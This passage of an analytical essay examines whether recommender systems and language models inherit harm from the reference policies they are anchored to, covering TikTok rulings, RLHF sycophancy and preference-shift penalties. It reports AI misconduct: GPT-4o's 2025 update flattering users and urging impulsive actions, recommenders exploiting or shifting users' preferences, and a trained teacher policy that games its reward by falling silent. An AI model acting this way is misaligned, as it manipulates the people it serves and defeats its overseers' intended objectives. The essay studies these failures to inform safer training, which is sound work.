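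The European Commission's main charge in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can then harm mental health, especially in minors and vulnerable adults.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

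If that conclusion about the button is right, it is good evidence of exploitation. Someone who presses "not interested" has said she doesn't want to see a subject, and a feed that soon returns to it is based on what she watches instead. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on such explicit statements than on viewing time. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

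TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review at the company. According to the report, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else could show how the changes affected users' well-being.

Two US juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. One, in Los Angeles, found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge denied requests for a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*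 (2026).

The New Mexico case was about consumer protection. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

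Neither verdict isolates the effect of recommendations. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, partly because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An anchor to the old recommender would preserve its choice of videos but would not affect whether the next video starts automatically.

Mike Masnick doubts that anyone can separate design from content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, in which every post shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted, so the features do harm only through the content they deliver. This is a reasonable objection to the legal theory, but it does not show that recommenders are harmless. If the harm depends on which posts people see, the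 system that picks them matters a great deal, and Masnick's example leaves out its influence by making every post alike.

In August 2026, a federal appeals court let about 2,400 addiction suits continue without deciding whether the liability shield applies (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). But a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

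### The feed as a mirror

Premise 4 conflicts with the view that a personalized feed simply shows people what they are interested in. Judge Edward Davila adopted a version of this view on August 5, 2026, when he refused to block key parts of a California law on feeds for minors. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had argued that the law restricts their freedom of speech. Davila answered that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, and that the company is not expressing an opinion about cats.

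The ruling was on a request for a preliminary injunction, so Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win on this point. A judge later refused again to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September, the companies took their request to an appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

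Davila's description of personalized feeds is compatible with exploitation, and he did not find that they are harmless. A feed that reflects what people watch also reflects their lapses, and it exaggerates them. A user who clicks on 30% of feuds and 20% of cooking lessons would see feuds 60% of the time if the feed showed videos in proportion to her clicks. A feed that always picks the video with the highest predicted click rate would show her only feuds.

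The mirror view has some support. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Milli and colleagues also cite research on the theory that YouTube's recommendations lead people toward extreme political videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for such content.

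The evidence for exploitation is moderate for political tweets on Twitter in early 2023, though the ranking system may have changed since. For TikTok, the evidence consists mainly of a regulator's preliminary findings, which the company disputes. The verdicts against Meta and YouTube suggest that their products can harm young people, but provide little evidence about the recommendations themselves.

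### Whether feeds change what people want

Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. In the Twitter audit, participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed. But they rated their feelings immediately after each tweet, and such reactions may fade within minutes.

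Lasting effects on political attitudes are harder to find. Milli and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Guess and others found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps, measured from two weeks to three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues cite other studies that also failed to find lasting changes in beliefs.

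These results cast doubt on the idea that ranking alone polarizes people within a few months, but they don't rule out other effects. If ranking leads writers to produce angrier posts, everyone sees those posts, including people whose own ranking the researchers changed. An experiment comparing two groups of users on the same service would miss that effect. A feed could also leave someone's views on the opposing party unchanged while getting them into the habit of watching videos until two in the morning.

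The Los Angeles verdict concerned compulsive use, but one person's history cannot show how common such a change is or how much the recommender contributed to it. The Commission's findings on TikTok are mostly about effects on mental health, which could occur without any change in what people want. The evidence for lasting preference shifts is therefore weaker than the evidence for exploitation for all of these services. Simulations can show how such shifts might arise, but they cannot show whether the shifts have occurred.

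### Whether training rewards the change

Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram to decide whether a system has an incentive to change its users. It has one if a path leads from its recommendations, through the user's later state, to the reward it is trained on. A click predictor trained on one recommendation at a time has no such path, because its reward depends only on whether the user clicks that recommendation. The path exists for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total watch time over a month. If one video gives a user a taste for similar videos, training also credits the system for the time the user spends watching those later in the month.

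Many platforms seem to be considering long-term objectives of this kind, and Carroll and colleagues note that one of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait. Optimizing over a month makes clickbait less rewarding but gives the system more to gain from forming habits in users, which are harder to detect.

Even a click predictor may come under similar pressure from the people who maintain it. Suppose a team tests two versions that predict clicks equally well. Version B happens to favor long video series, and after a month its users spend 2% more time in the app, so the team deploys it. The team has selected the version that builds habits, even though neither involved any planning. Carroll and colleagues describe this as pressure from the outer loop of training, retraining and adjusting settings. The pressure should be weak if each test lasts only two weeks and the habit takes months to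 form.

These mechanisms make rewarded shift plausible, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a major service. The Twitter audit compared two feeds at one point in time, and the Commission says it did not need access to TikTok's exact algorithm. To demonstrate rewarded shift, researchers would have to show that a recommender changed users' preferences and would have behaved differently if the change had brought no reward. That would require controlled experiments on the training process, which only the company can run. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to publish evidence of their own manipulation.

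Exploitation is enough to support premise 4. If a recommender gives too much probability to items that people would not endorse watching, an anchor preserves some of that excess whether or not the items also change people. Rewarded shift would make the problem worse, because the old policy might contain long-term strategies that nobody has identified, and a penalty for departing from that policy would help preserve them.

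### Other goals that shaped the old recommender

Engagement is rarely the only influence on a deployed recommender. Companies demote clickbait, and TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos, although the Commission considers its methods ineffective. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) combined several kinds of behavior into an estimate of whether a user values a tweet, and applied the method to millions of Twitter users. Other services survey users about their satisfaction. But survey answers are scarcer than clicks, and Milli and colleagues say that engagement is still the main target.

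An anchor preserves the effects of these other goals too. Suppose engagement tuning multiplied the odds of compulsive items by six, but training on satisfaction surveys divided them by three. The odds would double overall, so if compulsive items started at 20% of the feed, they would make up 33% of the deployed feed, compared with 60% under engagement tuning alone. A team that anchored a new policy to this feed would keep part of the surveys' benefit and part of the damage from engagement tuning.

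Retention, or whether people keep returning to a service, is harder to classify. People may return because they value the service or because they have formed a habit they would like to break, and optimizing for retention rewards both. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on it over the next month. If people who return every day regularly exceed the amount they chose, high retention is partly a sign of habit.

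## Whether language models start from a more neutral reference

According to Premise 5, language models start from a reference closer to a neutral human baseline than recommender systems do, so staying near it preserves less harm. This difference matters because a recommendation team might defend its anchor by pointing out that language-model developers have long used the same penalty. Here, a reference is neutral toward a goal if nobody selected its outputs for how well they served that goal.

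### Many writers and one recommender

The best argument for premise 5 is that the two kinds of data have different origins. People wrote the text on the internet to teach, sell, argue, gossip and keep records. Many hoped to influence their readers, but in different directions. By contrast, an exposure log records the choices of one system, which applied much the same objective to every user.

Pooling text from many writers dilutes the tilt of any one group. Suppose 20% of the passages from nine in ten writers are manipulative, compared with 60% of those from the tenth, a tilt as strong as the one in the invented feed. If everyone writes the same amount, only 24% of the pooled text is manipulative.

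Human writing still includes advertising, propaganda and fraud, and people wrote some of it to do well in engagement-ranked feeds. The manipulative share can also be higher than average for some prompts, because a language model predicts the next words from the context. Given the opening of a sales letter, it draws mainly on sales letters. If the tilted writers produced most of the text that resembles a prompt, the manipulative share for that prompt will be close to 60%, whatever the average is.

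### The reference that developers actually use

The reference has almost always learned from more than web text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a frozen copy of the model, taken after the model has been trained to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning) but before any reinforcement learning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the new policy where language quality is "known to be reasonable". Like Liang and Vlassis's remark about earlier recommenders, this concerns performance, not how the reference treats people.

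Some of the example answers come from older models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that "humans or existing models" write them. According to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned partly from worked reasoning by earlier DeepSeek models, and later from its own filtered outputs. Kuaishou similarly trains OneRec on the exposures that pass its play-duration filter.

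Other developers then started reinforcement learning from smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. A table in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several such runs, including Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR. Anchoring to such a model preserves part of the older model's objective, just as anchoring to an engagement-tuned recommender does. The rewards in the table were for accuracy and format, so inheriting them is mostly useful. The same process could also carry over a bias toward whatever pleases users.

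Some developers update the reference during training, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes. besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover* reports that DeepSeek updated the reference every 400 steps and set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, the same value some generative recommenders use.

Others have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples for tasks with rule-based rewards. Lambert adds GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Kimi K3, which has no reference policy. He and his co-authors tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

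The starting model still matters in these runs. Lambert cites research showing that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the starting model. He also cites a visual navigation study in which researchers trained models with one set of direction words and tested them with another. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. For recipes without a KL term, premise 5 is therefore a claim about the starting model. These recipes also weaken the recommendation team's defense, because the team appeals to a practice that is no longer standard where programs can check the answers.

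### Training on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. OpenAI says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on April 25 and began restoring an earlier version three days later.

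The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

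OpenAI's tests resembled a recommendation team's. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' ratings.

OpenAI attributed the flattery to the rewards rather than the reference. The case bears on premise 5 because if the company had kept the April model and used its answers as training examples for a successor, the flattery would have become part of the next reference.

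Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the reference and a biased reward interact. Let p be the share of sycophantic answers under the reference. Let m_1 be the average of exp(r/β) over its sycophantic answers, and m_0 the average over its other answers. At the exact solution, the share changes by

p·(1−p)·(m_1 − m_0) / Z, where Z = p·m_1 + (1−p)·m_0

If m_1 is 2 and m_0 is 1, a share of 1% rises to 2%, a share of 20% to 33%, and a share of 60% to 75%. A bad reward has little flattery to amplify when the reference almost never flatters, so a more neutral starting point does offer protection.

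Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they sampled several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest.

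The proposed remedy subtracts β·log(m_1/m_0) from the reward of every sycophantic answer whenever that amount is positive. This keeps the trained model exactly as sycophantic as the reference. In a feed that is already 60% compulsive videos, the same correction would leave the share at 60%.

US authorities have begun to pursue chatbot companies on grounds similar to those used against social media feeds. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight states sued the company in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. These are allegations, but they suggest that chatbots and feeds are coming to raise similar concerns.

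### A good policy, imperfectly modeled

An anchor can also fail when the people behind the reference are trustworthy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume the reference is a model of a demonstrator who would never cause a particular harm. They show that keeping a policy close to this model does not guarantee that it will stay close to the demonstrator.

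KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose a teacher never ignores a student, and a model of the teacher gives ignoring the student a probability of 0.001. The divergence from teacher to model is only 0.001 nats, an excellent fit. A new policy that copies the model has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the teacher is infinite because it sometimes ignores the student. Reinforcement learning can then make this rare behavior common if it earns a high reward.

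Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the record so far, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. The existing data fit both equally well, so if the longer program needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's.

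A trained policy can wait for such an event and then behave as the longer program predicts. The total penalty for the switch is at most about Δ·log 2 nats, where Δ is the number of extra bits in the longer program, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to the new behavior. If the program is 20 bits longer, the penalty is at most about 14 nats for as long as the policy runs.

The penalty does not depend on how well the demonstrator behaves. More data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow.

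No real system can run this ideal predictor, so the experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. The trained policy played a teacher and earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The reference was a copy of Mixtral without this reward training, and the policy's total divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

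The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had stopped talking, continued silence added very little divergence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the reference model but moved further than that from the people who wrote the model's training data. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the policy's distance from those people. They also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs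 because it did not learn to earn enough reward, so their results describe what successful optimization does but not how often it succeeds.

Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. For example, if one plausible model gives a teacher a 90% chance of answering a question and a 10% chance of changing the subject, and another gives 70% and 30%, the imitator uses 70% for answering and 10% for changing the subject. It asks a human for help in the remaining 20% of cases. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models.

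*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model instead of the reference policy. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without it. A recommender trained this way would not need an anchor to the old system, provided the reward model were also pessimistic about compulsive videos.

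### A bad policy, modeled well

A recommender can fail in the opposite way, when a model of the behavior policy's log accurately reproduces a policy that is itself harmful.

| Policy behind the reference | Model of that policy | What staying close to the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Accurate | Preserves good behavior |
| Good | Imperfect | Can allow behavior that the policy would never show |
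| Harmful | Accurate | Preserves the harm |
| Harmful | Imperfect | Preserves most of the harm and can allow new kinds |

Errors in modeling the old recommender and flaws in the recommender itself need different remedies. A pessimistic imitator guards against modeling errors, but if every plausible model of the old recommender gives compulsive videos 60% of the feed, the imitator will too. More logged data makes the imitator match the old recommender more closely, including the share it gives to compulsive videos.

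A recommender may have both problems. Suppose the deployed system completely blocks a class of videos. A network fitted to its log may still give those videos 0.1% of the probability, because the log doesn't distinguish blocked videos from ones that nobody saw. If their new reward exceeds that of everything else by 6.9 times β, the exact solution raises their share to about half. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.007 in reward is enough. The anchor is therefore not a reliable way to preserve the old system's rules, though a separate filter that runs after the model would still catch these videos.

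### What remains different about recommenders

Chatbots now share some of the recommender's problems, but the old recommender's owners tuned it on the responses of its current users, or people much like them. Chatbots first learn from web text, written mostly by people who didn't know the user. Approval ratings and live tests narrow this difference, because they select chatbots for their effect on current users.

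The old recommender has also shaped the evidence about what its users want. A user's viewing history contains mostly what the feed offered, and any new policy receives that history as part of its context x. This is true even if the feed hasn't changed anyone's tastes, and the evidence that feeds change tastes is weak. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has a milder form of the problem, and OpenAI says memory sometimes worsens sycophancy.

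The clearest difference is that a language model developer can go back to a model that has not yet learned from anyone's ratings of its answers. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from such a pretrained base model, so if the company distrusts its current reference, it can discard the fine-tuning and begin again. OneRec has no such starting point, because even its pretraining data were exposures chosen by Kuaishou's old system. A team could bring back an older recommender, but that version would usually have had engagement targets too, and it may not assign sensible probabilities to videos uploaded since.

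The references that developers use today differ in degree, since both reflect human choices and earlier optimization, but the recommender's has been optimized more for holding attention. They differ in kind because language-model developers usually still have a model from before that optimization began. This advantage could shrink as more of the text on the web comes from chatbots that learned from their users' approval.

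## Using the absence of a recommender as the reference

A recommendation team that has no model from before optimization for engagement could instead compare how users' tastes develop under a new recommender with how they would have developed without one. The team would have to decide what "no recommender" means.

### Three kinds of baseline

Researchers who study side effects in reinforcement learning face the same problem with agents that break things on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

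r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

Here, s is the state of the world, s' is a baseline state that represents no influence, and d measures how far s departs from s'. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi changes the world permanently, so the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of departure from the baseline. For a feed, the starting state might be a user's tastes on the day she signed up. If a friend later gets her into running, the penalty rises, and the recommender can lower it by drawing her back to her old interests.

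The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It accounts for the friend's influence, which would have happened anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise have destroyed it. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A recommender that helped someone learn to cook would similarly keep being penalized for her new interest until the interest faded.

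Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change. This baseline avoided both problems in the tests, but it works poorly when doing nothing is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. In a feed, "doing nothing" might mean letting the next video play automatically, and the penalty would then ignore any harm that autoplay causes.

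### Natural preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to changes in what users want. They choose a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially problematic, and treat departures from these as suspect, without trying to define harmful changes.

The researchers consider two safe shifts. The first is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice. The second is the natural preference shift, or how preferences would change without the recommender. Ideally, this would describe a user who could see everything available and had full control over how her tastes developed. Since nobody can observe such a user, the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations.

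They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and an item as a vector x, and measure engagement by the inner product xᵀu. In their simulation, both vectors are directions on a circle, so engagement is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The distance between the preferences that a policy π produces and the safe ones is

D = Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t^π − x_tᵀu_t^safe ]

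The items x_t are those the user picks under π. D is large if she engages with them much more than she would have with safe preferences. Suppose a feed moves her preferences from 130° to 270° and then supplies items at 270°. Her engagement with each item is 1, but it would have been −0.77 with her initial preferences, so each item adds 1.77 to D.

The training objective is engagement minus ν_1 times the distance from the initial preferences and ν_2 times the distance from the natural ones. Each distance contains the user's current engagement, so collecting terms gives, for each step,

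(1 − ν_1 − ν_2)·E[xᵀu^π] + ν_1·E[xᵀu_0] + ν_2·E[xᵀu^rnd]

Here u_0 is the user's initial preferences and u^rnd is the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The experiments weight the three terms equally, so an item scores well if it suits her current, initial, and random-feed preferences.

This penalizes changes in users' preferences rather than in recommendations. If someone has always loved cooking, the system can show her nothing but cooking lessons without penalty, even though a random feed would seldom include one. A KL penalty toward the random feed would be far more restrictive. Suppose one video in a thousand suits her, and the reward is higher for such videos by r, with r/β = ln 2. With the random feed as the reference, they would make up only 0.2% of her recommendations. Occupancy penalties also take users' states into account, but they penalize changes in what the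 system recommends as well.

The formula also has a serious limitation. If a user's preferences never change, the three terms are equal and the objective is plain engagement. A feed could exploit her weakness for celebrity feuds every evening without penalty. The evidence for exploitation is stronger than the evidence for lasting preference shifts, so this method targets the less well documented harm.

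### The experiment with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to test the method, so they simulated the users. These users start with preferences near 130°. Their choices are most predictable when their preferences are near 270°, so engagement is easiest to get there. Predictability has a second, weaker peak at 80°. The users tend to adopt preferences that suit the feed they expect to see. With random recommendations, their preferences drift toward 80°.

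The recommender cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers train a model of the user on 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long. They use 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. At each step, the user sees a list of items, called a slate, and picks one. A neural network takes the slates and choices so far and estimates the user's next preferences. The researchers assume they know the formula for how people choose, and they use it to convert this estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

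To predict the effect of a new policy, the method lets the policy propose a slate, draws a choice from the user model, adds both to the history and repeats. The penalty also requires an estimate of what the same user would want after a random feed. To estimate this, the method infers her initial preferences from her later choices, then runs the user model forward from those preferences under the random feed.

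The table shows total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for policies trained directly on those users. A myopic policy maximizes only the next step's score.

| Preferences used to measure engagement | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic with penalty | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
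| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning earned the most engagement by drawing users toward one narrow set of preferences. The items they ended up choosing had zero or negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would probably consider it large, since Kuaishou reported gains in viewing time of less than 2% in its live tests.

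The myopic policy also shifted preferences, though less strongly, without optimizing for those shifts. Shortening the period over which a recommender optimizes is therefore not enough to prevent them.

The penalized policy was bound to do well on measures it had trained on. A policy trained only on the learned user model faced a harder test, but it also worked on the simulated users themselves, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures. The learned model was less reliable about harmful policies. It estimated the total for an unpenalized policy at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For another, it estimated engagement after a random feed at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the unpenalized policies below the penalized ones.

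The test conditions were favorable. Half the histories came from a policy that picked slates at random, and the other half from one that showed a balanced slate at least 80% of the time, so the training data resembled the random feed that the model had to simulate. Real logs come from a recommender tuned for engagement and contain much less information about how users respond to such a feed. The policies also chose among only six kinds of slate, which left little room to exploit errors in the user model. A team choosing among millions of videos might still need to limit how far its recommendations move from familiar ones.

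Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users may behave differently. They also say that what they call "preferences" describes behavior in the moment, not what people want in the long term.

### Stationary preferences as the goal

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, go further and make unchanged preferences the goal. In their model, a user's preferences p_t move after each recommended item q_t according to

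p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η_t · (p_tᵀq_t) · q_t

They rescale the result to length 1. The user moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, and η_t sets how sensitive she is.

Maximizing engagement is almost trivial with such users. The recommender needs to learn very little about a user, because it can pick any item she likes even slightly and show it repeatedly until her preferences converge on it. Its total shortfall from a perfect score never exceeds a fixed amount, however long it runs.

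To keep a user's preferences stationary, Dean and Morgenstern reward p_tᵀp_0, the match between her current and initial preferences. Always showing her the closest available item fails unless it matches her preferences exactly, because they drift toward it. A suitable random mix of items can keep her preferences almost unchanged. For example, if two items lie 30° from her preferences on opposite sides, showing each half the time makes their effects roughly cancel.

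In general, if the system shows item i with probability α_i, the result depends on the matrix

Σ_i α_i · q_i q_iᵀ

If users become less sensitive over time, then under certain conditions their preferences converge, with high probability, to the direction in which this matrix is largest. The system therefore chooses the probabilities so that this direction is p_0, and the shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of time. In the two-item example, the matrix has size 0.75 along p_0 and 0.25 at right angles to it. If the items were 50° away on each side, the sizes would be 0.41 and 0.59, and the balance would be unstable because a small drift toward one item would increase that item's influence and move the user's preferences further toward it. The catalogue therefore has to include items fairly close to her tastes.

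The system also has to know p_0. Dean and Morgenstern show that it can, in principle, recover initial preferences from a user's reactions to a varied enough set of items, but they leave a method for noisy reactions to future work.

Their random mix is tailored to each user, but a feed that draws uniformly from the catalogue can move people a long way in the same model. If the catalogue has four items at +30° for every one at −30°, a user who starts at 0° ends up at about 23°. Dean and Morgenstern also cite a result by Hązła and others that a population almost surely splits toward two opposite poles when everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. The "natural" shift under a random feed could therefore include polarization.

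### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the recommender's reward for changing users' preferences rather than penalizing the changes. To score a recommendation, they calculate its later effects as if the user's preferences had developed under a default policy, such as a random feed. The recommender then gains nothing by giving the user a taste that is easier to satisfy. If she takes up running for her own reasons, it can still respond to her new interest.

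Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulator with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so accurate recommendations changed their preferences even when the recommender had no incentive to change them. A random recommender also caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which they say is hard to prove.

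### Learners and people leaving an addiction

Some people want their preferences to change. The invented numbers below show how Carroll and colleagues' equal-weight objective would treat four cases. Each row gives engagement with an item under the three sets of preferences.

| Item and user | Now | Initially | After a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lessons, for someone who has learned to enjoy them | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
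| Betting videos, for someone newly hooked on them | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Betting videos, for someone who has lost interest in them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Travel videos, for any of these users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When someone has newly come to like Spanish lessons or betting videos, the objective ranks travel videos higher. This protects the new gambler but also takes the lessons away from the learner. The numbers for these two people are identical, so no choice of weights could treat them differently.

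For the person who has given up betting, the objective ranks betting videos first because they suit her earlier self. If the videos revived her old habit, the total would rise to 2.7, so a system that plans ahead would have an incentive to cause a relapse. The ranking depends on what would have happened without the recommender. If her interest in betting would also have faded to 0.1 with a random feed, the total for betting videos falls to 1.1 and travel videos come first.

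*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes the random-feed baseline for this reason. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy Spanish or wanting to stop enjoying betting. The paper argues that only knowledge of meta-preferences can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones.

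A service could ask users directly whether they welcome a change in their opinions, and some of their behavior may also reveal this. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) models people who use a platform less to limit how far it moves their opinions. If everyone else in the model stays passive, the opinions of someone who cuts back drift less, on average, than those of someone with a fixed level of use. Cutting back could therefore be a sign that a change is unwelcome, though people also use an app less when they are busy or bored.

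Carroll and a partly different group of colleagues had similar reservations in later work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They find that each either can encourage unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Relying on natural shifts, in particular, means giving up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone.

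Using natural shifts as the reference can also fail to prevent influence. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Without the system, he never pursues poetry and keeps the ambition. A system that serves the preferences he would have without it will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

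### What a random feed contains

A random selection from a large video service would consist mostly of videos that a given person has no interest in. Many people would close the app within minutes, and their tastes would then depend on whatever they did instead. The simulated users in the 2022 experiment could not leave, because they had to pick something from every slate.

Someone who did stay might see violent or fraudulent videos that the usual recommender demotes. If she developed a taste for violence, the method would treat that taste as natural and give credit to recommendations that suited it. A team could remove such videos before selecting videos at random, but the reference would then depend partly on what the team chose to remove.

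Random selection removes the old recommender's choice of what to show each person, but not its influence on what creators have uploaded.

### Users whom the old recommender has already shaped

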